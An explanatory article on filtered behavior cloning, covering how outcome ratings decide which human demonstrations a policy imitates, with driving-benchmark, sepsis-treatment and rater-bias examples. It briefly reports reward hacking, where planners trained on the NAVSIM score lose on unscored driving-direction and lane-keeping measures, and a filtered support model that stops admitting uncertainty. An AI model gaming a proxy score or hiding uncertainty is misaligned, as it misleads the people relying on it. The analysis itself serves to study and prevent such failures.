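# Choosing which humans to imitate when demonstrations are filtered by outcome ratings

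## How a policy learns from rated human demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from recordings of people. Engineers use it for tasks that people do well but struggle to describe, such as merging into motorway traffic or calming an angry customer, because it spares them from writing rules. The program also copies people's mistakes and quirks. To limit this, developers commonly score the recordings by how things turned out and train on the ones with good scores, so the scoring determines which people the program copies.

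A *policy* is the trained rule that maps a situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In a self-driving car, the situation might be the camera images and current speed, and the action a steering angle. In a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next word or word fragment. A *demonstration* is a recording of what a person did, used as an example to copy. Its *trajectory* is its sequence of situations $s$ and actions $a$, written $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$. The *return* $R(\tau)$ is the total reward recorded over a trajectory. In the simplest case, it is a single mark at the end, 1 for success or 0 for failure. An *outcome rating* is any score based on a demonstration's result, including a return, a success label, a grade from a hired rater or a customer's stars.

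### Behavior cloning

The simplest form of imitation learning is *behavior cloning*, which trains a policy to predict what the demonstrator did in a given situation. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) traces the method to 1991 work by Dean Pomerleau, whose neural network steered a van.

The recipe in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) is short. Break every trajectory into separate pairs of situation and action, and pool the pairs. Draw a small random batch, compare the policy's action in each situation with the demonstrator's, and adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ to shrink the difference. Repeat until the error stops falling. When the policy outputs probabilities, the usual objective over a dataset $D$ is

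$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. Developers of language models call the same procedure supervised fine-tuning.

This formula does not depend on how a trajectory ended. With enough data and a flexible enough model, it is maximized when the policy's action probabilities match the demonstrators' frequencies. If a fifth of the drivers in a dataset roll through stop signs, the ideal clone does so with probability one fifth. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes the training as matching a distribution of behavior rather than directly maximizing return. Real datasets make the problem worse because the people in them differ in skill. *Learning from the Best* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026) points out that robot data includes uneven operators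 and artifacts of remote control, and that standard cloning gives all of it equal weight. Ratings are appealing because they offer a way to distinguish better demonstrations from worse ones.

### Three ways to use a rating

A developer can discard the demonstrations with low ratings and train the policy to imitate the rest, which is called *filtered behavior cloning*. The developer can also weight each demonstration by its rating, so that higher-rated ones influence the policy more. A third option is to train a return-conditioned policy, which learns from all the demonstrations with the return as an extra input, and to set that input to a high value when using the policy. *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta, 2020) treats all three as ways of improving the data without changing the learning method.

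Discarding is a special case of weighting, with weights of 0 and 1. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows for language models that dropping the bad trajectories and cloning the rest in proportion to reward fits the policy to the original distribution multiplied by the reward. A developer who filters is therefore still cloning a population of demonstrators, though one that never existed as such, and its makeup is worth knowing.

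### What a filter does to the data

Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability of a trajectory in the full dataset and $k(\tau)$ the chance that the filter keeps it. The chance can lie strictly between 0 and 1, because two raters may disagree about the same reply. By Bayes' rule the kept distribution is

$$p(\tau \mid \text{kept}) = \frac{p(\tau)\,k(\tau)}{K}, \qquad K = \sum_\tau p(\tau)\,k(\tau),$$

with $K$ the overall keep rate. The identity holds for groups of trajectories too. Take any feature of a demonstration: its share of the kept data is its share of the full data, times its own *retention rate* (the fraction of demonstrations with that feature that survive), divided by $K$. A feature with an above-average retention rate becomes more common, whatever the reason for the high rate.

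In an invented example, a company has 1,000 replies written by its support staff and wants to train a model on the good ones. In 200 of the replies, the writer admits to being unsure about something. Raters rate 30% of those as good, compared with 60% of the other 800.

| Kind of reply | Written | Pass rate | Kept | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits uncertainty | 200 | 30% | 60 | 20% | 11% |
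| Does not | 800 | 60% | 480 | 80% | 89% |
| All | 1,000 | 54% | 540 | 100% | 100% |

A model trained to imitate the 540 kept replies admits uncertainty about half as often as the staff did, though nobody asked for this change. The rating guidelines may not mention uncertainty, but perhaps raters in a hurry find hedged replies less satisfying.

Each round of filtering multiplies the odds that a reply admits uncertainty by the ratio of the two pass rates, here one half, so the first round lowers them from 1:4 to 1:8. If the company then lets the model write the next 1,000 replies and applies the same filter with the same raters, the odds fall to 1:16. After five rounds they are 1:128, and less than 1% of replies admit uncertainty. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves more generally that, under mild conditions, repeating this update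 converges to the best success rate achievable with actions that the original policy took with some probability. In the example, the limit is a model that never admits uncertainty. Because the update cannot add new actions, filtering also cannot supply good behavior that no demonstrator showed.

Within a single situation the identity takes a form that explains when filtering does much at all. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the chance that a trajectory passes once the demonstrator has taken action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V(s)$ the average of that chance over everything demonstrators do there. Perfect cloning of the kept data gives

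$$\pi_{+}(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the demonstrators' own policy. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, showed that this is the exact solution to a cautious optimization problem: improve the success rate as far as possible while staying within a set distance of the demonstrators, with the distance fixed by how much their choices affected success. It follows that perfect cloning of successes never lowers the success rate. It may barely raise it, though. In Russo's example two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and demonstrators choose evenly between them. Filtering lifts the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, one hundredth of the available gain. The guarantee concerns exact cloning, and a policy fitted to a few hundred demonstrations can fall short of it.

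### Why cloning kept data resembles reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning methods improve a policy by directly maximizing expected reward, usually through trial and error. Filtered cloning involves no trials and no explicit maximization, yet it often works about as well. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) builds on older results to explain that this is because cloning the kept data raises a lower bound on expected reward.

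Suppose the reward is yes or no, so $R(\tau)$ is 1 or 0, and the filter keeps exactly the successes. The quantity to maximize is the policy's chance of success,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau),$$

where $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy, acting in the world, produces $\tau$. Write $p_0$ for the demonstrators' distribution and $q(\tau) = p_0(\tau)R(\tau)/K$ for the kept one. Assume that the policy never does anything the demonstrators never did. (Without the assumption the first line below becomes an inequality in the helpful direction.) Multiply and divide by $q$:

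$$J(\theta) = \sum_{\tau\ \text{kept}} q(\tau)\,\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{q(\tau)}.$$

This is an average, over kept demonstrations, of the ratio $p_\theta/q$. Now take logarithms. The logarithm curves downward, and for such functions Jensen's inequality says that the log of an average is at least the average of the logs:

$$\log J(\theta) \;\ge\; \sum_{\tau\ \text{kept}} q(\tau)\log\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{q(\tau)} \;=\; \mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(\tau)].$$

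The last term does not involve $\theta$. The other one breaks up, because $p_\theta(\tau)$ is a product of the probability of the starting situation, the probabilities with which the world moves from one situation to the next, and the policy's probabilities for its actions. Only the actions depend on $\theta$. What remains is

$$\log J(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] + \text{constant},$$

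and the expectation on the right is the behavior cloning objective on the kept demonstrations.

The 2020 essay by Eysenbach and colleagues derives the objective using Jensen's inequality. Qin and Springenberg reach the same training objective by applying a different inequality, $x \ge 1 + \log x$, to the ratio $p_\theta/p_0$, which bounds $J$ itself instead of its logarithm. They then drop the constant. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) restates the result and also drops it. This does not affect training, because a constant does not change which policy maximizes the bound. But it makes the bound uninformative for a language model, because the log of a probability is never positive and so the inequality without its constant holds for every policy, good or bad.

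### Where the bound is loose

Jensen's inequality is an equality when the ratio $p_\theta/q$ is the same for every kept demonstration. If training begins from a policy that copies the unfiltered demonstrators, the ratio starts at $K$ for all of them, and the bound equals the true success rate. As training moves the policy away from the demonstrators, the ratio becomes uneven and the bound can fall below the true success rate.

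Qin and Springenberg use two levers to show the limitation of imitating only successful demonstrations. The left lever works half the time and the right lever always works. Demonstrators pull each equally often, so they succeed 75% of the time. Right pulls outnumber left pulls two to one among the successes, so a policy that imitates only the successes pulls right two thirds of the time. It succeeds about 83% of the time, which is better than the demonstrators but well short of the 100% it would reach by always pulling right.

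The bound gives the best policy the worst possible score. For the clone, it works out to a success rate of about 0.79, against a true 0.83. The policy that always pulls right has a true success rate of 1, but its bound is minus infinity because it gives zero probability to the left pulls in the kept data. Those left pulls succeeded by luck, which a yes/no filter can't show. Russo makes the related point that successful trajectories over-represent good luck as well as good actions, while a policy can copy only the actions.

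To remedy this, Qin and Springenberg multiply each kept demonstration by an importance weight, the ratio $p_{\text{old}}(\tau)/p_0(\tau)$, where $p_{\text{old}}$ comes from a slightly out-of-date copy of the policy in training. In the lever example, after the first round of cloning, right pulls get a weight of 4/3 and left pulls 2/3. Right pulls now outweigh left pulls four to one, then eight to one in the next round, and the policy drifts toward always pulling right. This works because $p_0$ reflects how often demonstrators pulled each lever before filtering, which preserves some information about the failures. The bound tightens as the old copy approaches the current policy. The weights can also grow so large that a handful of demonstrations dominate, so Qin and Springenberg clip or smooth them.

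In their main test, Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open language model, on 1,000 curated solutions to reasoning problems. On the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, plain cloning of this dataset scored 56.7% and the weighted version scored 66.7%, a difference of three problems out of 30. The score rose from 60.6% to 64.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and hardly changed on the easier MATH 500. The demonstrator was another model, Google's Gemini Flash. Its probabilities were unavailable, so Qin and Springenberg used their own starting model instead to compute $p_0$. The result therefore supports the recipe more than the theory behind it.

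The simulated robot tasks distinguish the effects of two changes. The first is to sample better demonstrations more often, according to how many quality thresholds each has passed. The second adds importance weights to this sampling. The first three rows of the table use the top 10% of mixed-quality recordings of a simulated body learning to move. The last row uses a simulated kitchen, where the policy first trained on other data.

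| Task | Cloning the kept data | Better demonstrations sampled more often | The same, with importance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 35.1 | 39.3 | 40.9 |
| Hopper | 79.0 | 84.9 | 85.0 |
| Walker | 58.8 | 66.2 | 75.8 |
| Kitchen | 45.6 | 58.2 | 61.8 |

Grading the demonstrations more finely produced most of the gain, except on the walker. Neither change made a clear difference when the recordings already came from expert policies.

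Later work suggests that the reweighting should be combined with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, observed that plain fine-tuning gives the most weight to the demonstrated words that the model assigns the lowest probability. They cancelled this effect by multiplying each word's loss by the model's own probability for it. A small mathematics model averaged 15.9 over five benchmarks before training, 18.0 after plain fine-tuning and 31.6 with their change. Zhu and colleagues tried the same method on 10,000 medical questions with a different model, and accuracy fell from 31.4% to 29.2%. They attribute the drop to a feedback loop in which training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. Adding the penalty raised accuracy to 42.0%.

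All of these methods make better use of whatever signal the filter supplies, which has both benefits and drawbacks for the support replies. Importance weighting would treat an admission of uncertainty exactly as it treats a pull on the left lever, and would drive the probability of such an admission toward zero.

### What the rating leaves out

The $J$ in the derivation is the expected rating. This may not be what the developer cares about, and no inequality can establish whether it is. A *proxy objective* is a measured quantity used in place of what the developer wants, and the two can differ. For example, a rater's verdict on a support reply is a proxy for whether the reply helped.

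The pass rate can rise while fewer customers are correctly informed. Suppose that, in the invented example, 90% of the replies admitting uncertainty leave the customer correctly informed, against 70% of the others, and that within each kind the raters' verdicts are unrelated to whether the customer was correctly informed. Cloning the kept replies then raises the pass rate from the staff's 54% to about 57%, as the theory predicts, but lowers the share of correctly informed customers from 74% to about 72%.

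*Correlated Proxies* (2024) formalizes the idea by defining a proxy relative to a base policy, as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward on the situations and actions that policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy already earned. For filtered cloning, the natural base policy is the demonstrators' own behavior, so a fair test is whether filtering yields more true reward than copying everyone.

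By that definition, the raters' verdict in the example is not even a proxy, because it correlates negatively with correct information. A developer who compared the two would notice this, but could miss a subtler problem. Easy questions tend to get replies that both satisfy raters and inform customers, and hard questions tend to get replies that do neither, so the two scores can correlate well across the whole log. But the policy does not choose its questions, and Russo shows that the effect on the true objective depends on the correlation among the actions available in the same situation. If raters prefer the confident reply to the honest one on a hard question, filtering does harm there even if the overall correlation is high.

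The model can also learn unwanted behavior when the ratings have no flaw. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 replies come from long-serving staff, who know the products better and also write more formally. Raters pass 66% of their replies and 46% of everyone else's, purely for accuracy, so the long-serving staff's share of the data rises from 40% to 49% after filtering. The model sees only the customer's question and the reply, with no record of who wrote it or why it passed, so it learns the formality along with the accuracy, even though the raters didn't select for formality and the developer only wanted well-informed customers. Better guidelines for raters could fix the treatment of uncertainty but not the formality, which the developer would find only by comparing the kept replies with the discarded ones.

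## Choosing the outcome to rate demonstrations by

A developer has to choose an outcome to rate demonstrations by before filtering them. Possible outcomes differ in what they measure, what they omit and how soon they are known.

| Signal | Example from driving | When it arrives | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | The car reached its destination without a crash | At the end of the trip | How close it came to crashing |
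| Summed reward | Points for distance covered, minus points for hard braking | Piece by piece, with the total at the end | Anything without a points value |
| Formula over several measures | A benchmark's driving score | As soon as a simulator has run the path | Anything without a term, and differences within a pass or a fail |
| Later real-world result | Accidents over the following year | Months afterward | Which decision made the difference |

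A success label is easy to collect, but a driver who misses a cyclist by ten centimeters earns the same label as one who leaves two meters. A summed reward can separate the two if someone has assigned a value to the gap, but a driver can still make up for a near miss by covering more distance. A formula can prevent this by setting the whole score to zero for certain failures. Developers can also ask people for grades, as the Waymo driving benchmark does. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) contrast the benchmark's human ratings with rule-based scores in *NTR*. Human grades also introduce the raters' biases.

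Later outcomes are closest to what people want but hardest to trace back to an action. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a paper on AI advice for treating sepsis, notes that treatment decisions strongly influence outcomes on average, but their influence on an individual patient's outcome is largely unknowable. This is a problem for outcome filtering, which keeps or drops each patient's treatment according to that patient's outcome.

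### The NAVSIM driving score

NAVSIM is a benchmark for self-driving software, built from recordings of human drivers in real traffic. The software sees the start of a scene and plans a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then drives a model car along that path while the other road users repeat what they did in the recording, whatever the car does. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, scores the result as

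$$\text{score} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12},$$

usually multiplied by 100. The terms are:

- $NC$, no at-fault collision: 0 if the car is at fault in hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and otherwise 1.
- $DAC$, drivable-area compliance: 0 if the car leaves the road.
- $EP$, ego progress: the distance the car covers along its route, divided by the distance that a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed finds possible in the same scene, up to a maximum of 1.
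- $TTC$, time to collision: 0 if at any moment the car would be too close in time to a collision by holding its speed and heading.
- $C$, comfort: 1 if acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within fixed limits.

The first two terms multiply everything else, so no amount of progress makes up for hitting a person. The other three are added with fixed weights, so a gain in one can offset a loss in another. When every term except $EP$ is perfect, the score is $(7 + 5\,EP)/12$, which gives most of the values in the following table.

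| What happens in the scene | Score |
|---|---|
| The driver matches the planner's distance | 100 |
| Covers 88% of it | 95.0 |
| Covers 80% of it | 91.7 |
| Covers 60% of it | 83.3 |
| Matches it, but fails on comfort | 83.3 |
| Matches it, but fails on time to collision | 58.3 |
| Hits a cyclist | 0 |

Suppose a developer keeps only demonstrations that score at least 95. Solving $(7 + 5\,EP)/12 \ge 0.95$ gives $EP \ge 0.88$. If the planner could cover 30 meters in the four seconds, a driver who covers 24, perhaps because someone on the curb looks ready to step out, scores 91.7 and is excluded from the data. To be included, the driver would have to cover 26.4 meters, averaging 24 km/h instead of 22. The cut-off therefore unintentionally filters out patient driving.

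The cutoff is also in an unfortunate place, because the typical human driver scores almost exactly at it. Human drivers in NAVSIM's test set average 87.5 for progress and 94.8 overall.

*NAVSIM* measures progress against the distance covered by a planner, PDM-Closed, and describes that distance as an approximate safe upper bound. But in the published results that *TerraTransfer++* (2026) and *Driving on Registers* (2026) list, PDM-Closed scores 99.9 for progress, 94.6 for avoiding collisions and 89.9 for time to collision, while the humans score 87.5, 100 and 100. A driver can therefore lose points for making less progress than a planner that has more collisions.

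That comparison makes the humans look better than they are, because the benchmark's builders had already filtered the scenes by the same score. They dropped every scene in which the human scored below 80, to remove labeling errors and make sure that each scene had an acceptable solution. Any human path with an at-fault collision, a road departure or a time-to-collision failure scores at most 58.3, so the humans' perfect marks on those terms result from the filter. The filter also removed patient drivers before any later filter ran. With everything else perfect, a score of 80 requires progress of 0.52, which excludes drivers who covered less than about half the planner's distance (except where the planner itself could cover less than 5 meters, since the score then ignores low progress).

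### DriveSTA and the human paths below 95

A recording contains one human path per scene, though better paths may have been possible. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes DriveSTA, a system that searches for them. It starts from the human path and bends it smoothly, so that the car still passes through the first recorded position but ends up farther ahead, farther back or to one side. The simulator drives and scores every path. At first the endpoint can move up to 8 meters forward, 5 back and 3 to either side. If the search finds too few good paths, the range grows to 40 meters forward, 15 back and 12 to either side. A quarter of the attempts explore broadly, and the rest concentrate around paths that have scored well so far.

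To become a training target, a path must score at least 95, with full marks on collisions, drivable area, time to collision, comfort and driving direction. Only progress can fall short, so the threshold in effect requires progress of at least 0.88. The path must also be physically plausible, with a speed of no more than 25 meters per second and limits on acceleration, jerk and cornering, and it must be close enough to what the simulated car can follow. It must also differ by at least 25 centimeters on average from every target already chosen. Each scene keeps up to 32 targets.

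The search produced 2.61 million targets in 95,998 scenes. The targets score 99.66 on average, compared with 95.27 for the humans in the same scenes, and in 55% of those scenes at least one target outscores the human. In a matched comparison on real data, adding the targets raised the planner's score from 93.8 to 94.4.

DriveSTA's planner still learns from the human path in every scene, so the threshold removes no human demonstrations. According to the appendix, the human paths average 94.92. If a developer applied the same cut-off to them, it would remove the 45,413 that score below 95, about 44% of the total. Of those, 45,253 lose weighted points only on progress.

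NAVSIM's earlier selection left no human paths with safety failures, so a human in this data can lose points only on progress or comfort, and human drivers almost never fail on comfort. The figure is therefore weak evidence about how people drive in general, but it does show that a cut-off of 95 would select almost entirely for progress on this data. A developer might describe such a filter as "keeping the best drivers", which would be true in the sense that it keeps the drivers who covered the most ground.

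### Slow humans or an undervalued wait

The human drivers may simply have been slow. DriveSTA's best target in a scene scores 4.65 points higher than the human on average. If the whole gain comes from progress, which the screening rules make likely, it amounts to about 11% of the planner's distance, without lowering any safety term. People daydream at the wheel and hesitate at gaps they could have taken, and a passenger in a self-driving taxi might reasonably prefer a policy that doesn't copy these habits.

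The formula may instead undervalue waiting. The simulation replays what other road users did when the human waited. A pedestrian who stayed on the curb because the car was slowing will stay there even when the simulated car speeds up, so the bolder path looks safe. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that logged traffic cannot capture responses to a different plan. The score also depends only on a map and the labeled positions of objects, so it cannot reflect that a driver slowed down because a child was looking the wrong way.

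Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, tested this on scenes in which the human's progress was at most 0.75. They paired the human path with an alternative that made at least 0.2 more progress, with both paths perfect on every other term. The formula always rates the alternative higher, but a human annotator preferred the human path in 304 of 503 pairs, or 60%.

The study's main author did the annotation and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. The more important finding is that the human was too slow in a large minority of scenes, while the caution seemed justified in a majority. A cut-off of 95 would throw out all 503 human paths, because progress of 0.75 caps the score at 89.6.

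NAVSIM's second version includes a partial remedy. *PlanWAM* (2026) says that whenever the human scores 0 on a term, the evaluator gives the software full marks for that term, assuming the rule didn't fit the scene. This helps when a human crosses a lane line to get around a parked truck, but not when a patient human gets a progress score of 0.8, because the exemption applies only to scores of 0.

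The new version also adds terms to the average, which lowers the weight of progress from 5 in 12 to 5 in 16. If everything else is perfect, a demonstration now needs progress of only 0.84 to reach a cut-off of 95. A developer who upgraded the benchmark but kept the same cut-off would start copying a somewhat different set of drivers.

### Behavior without a term

The formula includes progress, but its original version gives zero weight to driving on the correct side of the road. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built 42 pairs of paths that matched in speed and on the scored terms, but one path in each pair ran against traffic. The wrong-way paths covered an average of 8.8 meters against traffic. The average difference in score was 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

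A term can also be included in the score and hardly affect it. Comfort has a sixth of the weight in the average, yet Zhu, Qu and colleagues found that it failed in only 0.14% of their evaluations. Everything inside the limits counts as equally comfortable, so a smooth driver gets the same comfort score as one who barely stays within them.

These gaps matter more once the score becomes a training target, because unscored behaviors can get worse as the score rises, though they don't always. Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *NORD*, used the score directly as the reward in reinforcement learning and raised their planner's score from 76.7 to 85.6. Zhu, Qu and colleagues compared several planners before and after such training. The score of one version of the ReCogDrive planner rose from 86.3 to 90.5, but two unscored measures fell, compliance with driving direction from 98.0 to 96.7 and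 lane keeping from 86.0 to 80.2. The NORD planner improved on all three.

When a score omits some aspect of good driving, filtering does less harm than reinforcement learning because it can only choose among paths that people drove, and few people drive into oncoming traffic. Omissions are a concern mainly where demonstrators differ. For example, the original NAVSIM score ignores stop signs and traffic lights. A driver who rolls through a stop sign gains progress and loses no points, so filtering keeps rolling stops at a higher rate than full stops, other things being equal.

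### When the outcome reflects the case

Dividing a driver's progress by the planner's distance in the same scene corrects for difficulty, because heavy traffic slows both the driver and the planner. Many outcome ratings have no such correction, so people who take on hard cases look bad.

Take two invented doctors who treat 100 patients each. Doctor A gets most of the severe cases.

| | Severe cases who survive | Mild cases who survive | All who survive |
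|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 48 of 80 (60%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 67 of 100 |
| Doctor B | 10 of 20 (50%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | 82 of 100 |

Doctor A does better with both kinds of patient but worse overall. A developer who chose which doctor to imitate by overall survival rate would choose the wrong one. Statisticians call this *confounding* because severity affects both which doctor a patient sees and whether the patient lives. The standard correction is *case-mix adjustment*, which compares the doctors as if they had treated the same patients. If half of each doctor's cases were severe and half mild, Doctor A would save 77.5% of patients and Doctor B 70%.

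Filtering individual treatments instead of whole doctors makes part of this adjustment automatically. By the identity in the previous section, cloning the survivors' treatments changes the frequency of each action according to how well it does *within a situation*. If the policy's inputs include severity, the filter compares treatments for severe patients only with each other. However, it also removes a larger share of the severe cases, where the policy most needs examples. Severe cases make up half of the full dataset but only 58 of the 149 survivors (39%).

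None of this helps when the records don't show how sick patients are. Suppose 200 patients have identical records, but a doctor at the bedside can see that 100 of them are sicker. Doctors give a drug to 80 of the sicker patients and 20 of the others. The drug adds 10 percentage points to everyone's chance of survival, raising it from 40% to 50% for the sicker patients and from 80% to 90% for the others. Of the 100 treated patients, 58 survive, and of the 100 untreated, 72 do. A policy that clones the survivors' treatments gives the drug 45% of the time, compared with 50% for the doctors. The policy gives the drug less often even though it helps everyone, and no calculation on these records alone could reveal the mistake.

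The cautious driver is in the same position as the bedside doctor. The planner's distance accounts for the labeled traffic but not for the child looking the wrong way, so a driver who responds well to a difficulty missing from the labels appears to perform poorly.

Adjustment has two further limits. If only Doctor A treats the very worst cases, there is no other doctor to compare A with on those cases. And adjusting for something the treatment itself changed, such as blood pressure measured an hour after giving a drug to raise it, removes part of the effect the developer wanted to measure.

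### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn treatment from doctors' records and patients' survival is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). Sepsis is organ failure caused by infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but disagree about how much of each to give.

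The AI Clinician learned from 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston. Komorowski and colleagues divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, sorted the blocks into 750 patient states using 48 variables, and sorted the doctors' doses into 25 combinations. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards. The AI Clinician used reinforcement learning instead of filtered cloning, so it estimated the average eventual reward of each dose in each state and recommended the dose with the highest estimate.

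On records from 79,073 other admissions, the estimated value of the model's recommendations was 84.5 on the reward scale, against 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. The model recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the model recommended.

The study's own percentages weaken the support that last finding provides. Doctors gave no vasopressor 83% of the time, and the AI Clinician would have given none 70% of the time, so the two must have agreed on giving none at least 53% of the time. They agreed closely on vasopressors 58% of the time in total. So in at least nine tenths of the cases where they agreed, the doctor gave no vasopressor and the system recommended none. Patients in such cases tend to be less sick, so we would expect low mortality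 among them whether or not the advice was good.

The estimated value of 84.5 comes from reweighting recorded patients by how closely their treatment resembled the system's advice. This form of case-mix adjustment works only if the 48 variables capture what the doctors were responding to.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) raised a different objection in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Among severely ill patients, the usual treatments have consistently low rewards, because many of these patients die under any treatment. Rare treatments can have high estimates based on very few patients, so a system that always picks the highest estimate may recommend something unusual and dangerous. Komorowski and colleagues excluded options that appeared fewer than five times, but five is a small number. If half of such patients survive, all five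 given a treatment will survive by luck about 3% of the time, and with 750 states and up to 25 doses in each, there are many chances for this to happen.

Filtered cloning is less prone to this problem because it starts from how often doctors chose a treatment. Suppose doctors gave a treatment to 1% of the patients in some state, and all of those patients survived, compared with half of all patients in that state. The cloned policy would use the treatment 2% of the time, while the AI Clinician could recommend it for everyone in that state.

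Later studies have mostly kept this approach and its difficulties. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) let the doses vary continuously and again reported that mortality was generally lower where doctors stayed close to the model, so the same question remains about who those patients were. In *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, doctors gave neither fluids nor vasopressors about 25% of the time, and every learned policy chose that option less often. The doctors may have been too passive, or they may have held back because of something the data didn't show. The records can't settle which, just as the NAVSIM score can't settle whether a driver was slow.

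Timing is also a problem. According to Developments Today's *Researchers identify a hidden error in sepsis AI research*, Shengpu Tang of Emory University and colleagues found that most of the past decade's reinforcement-learning papers on sepsis, including their own, have a misaligned timeline. Long time blocks allow such errors. If the average blood pressure in a four-hour block already reflects a drug given during that block, the model treats a result of the treatment as a reason for it.

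One response is to use a signal that arrives sooner than death or survival. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of a study on when to start the drug vasopressin, describes a reward that includes a point for a drop in a standard organ-failure score. This ties the reward more closely to particular decisions, but the score is a proxy and can improve in a patient who later dies. The review also suggests that reinforcement learning can avoid confounding better than an ordinary observational study because it combines changing measurements more flexibly. This is plausible for recorded measurements, but flexibility doesn't help with measurements that nobody took.

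A developer can also rate the decision itself instead of the patient's outcome. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) does this with a grid of possible treatments for each case, where experts score the quality of every cell. A doctor who makes a good decision for a dying patient then gets credit for it, as long as the experts can recognize a good decision.

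### Questions to answer before adopting a rating

A developer can answer most of these before training anything.

1. What does the cut-off require of each term when the others are perfect? For NAVSIM this takes one line of algebra. The harder part is deciding whether a careful person would always meet the requirement.
2. Has someone already filtered on the same rating? If so, some terms may no longer vary, and the cut-off will act on whatever is left.
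3. What could a demonstrator do differently without changing the score? Altering a few demonstrations and rescoring them, as Zhu, Qu and colleagues did with wrong-way driving, is a cheap way to find out.
4. Does the rating compare people who faced the same situation? If hard cases go to particular people, the developer needs an adjustment for difficulty, and enough overlap between their cases to make one.
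5. What did the demonstrator know that the record doesn't contain? Drivers and doctors can often answer this if someone asks them, and their answers show where the adjustment will fail.
6. How much happened between the action and the result? The more that did, the less a single good or bad outcome reveals about the action, and the more demonstrations the developer needs.
7. Do people who know the work agree that the rejected demonstrations are worse? A few dozen from just below the cut-off would be a reasonable start. If the reviewers prefer the rejected demonstration as often as Song's annotator did, the developer should change the rating before moving the cut-off.

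## Choosing the raters and finding their biases

A formula gives the same path the same score every time, but it can only score what someone wrote into it. Human raters can notice things the formula leaves out, such as a child on the curb who is looking the wrong way. They also make errors that a formula doesn't, and a policy that imitates the demonstrations they approve of learns some of those errors.

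Four kinds of error matter most here. *Severity* is a rater's habit of grading low. The *halo effect* occurs when a rater's general impression influences every specific grade, so that a driver who steers smoothly also gets high marks for reacting quickly. *Group bias* is grading the same work differently depending on who did it. Raters can also prefer what is pleasant to watch or read over what is right, as in the support example, where they passed confident replies more often than honest ones.

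### What averaging removes

Suppose rater $r$ gives demonstration $i$ the grade

$$y_{ir} = q_i + b_i + c_r + e_{ir}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the demonstration's quality, and $b_i$ is a bias toward or against it that all the raters share. The term $c_r$ is how far above or below the average rater this one tends to grade, and $e_{ir}$ covers everything peculiar to this rater and this demonstration, such as a bad mood. The average over $n$ raters is

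$$\bar y_i = q_i + b_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r}\,(c_r + e_{ir}).$$

If the developer draws the raters independently, the variance of the last term shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so severity has less effect as raters are added. The shared bias $b_i$ does not shrink. The other three kinds of error can be shared or specific to individual raters. For example, a halo is part of $e_{ir}$ and averages out if only one rater sees it, but it is part of $b_i$ if most people see it.

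Averaging can even strengthen the effect of a shared bias on a filter. Suppose half of a company's support replies are warm and half are blunt, and both kinds are equally good on average. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 point on a ten-point scale, and each rater's personal errors have one of 1.5 points. All raters give blunt replies half a point too little. The company sends each reply to its own random set of raters and keeps the fifth with the highest averages. With bell-shaped distributions, the result is:

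| Raters per reply | Warm replies kept | Blunt replies kept | Blunt share of kept data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 16% | 40% |
| 9 | 26% | 14% | 35% |
| Unlimited | 27% | 13% | 33% |

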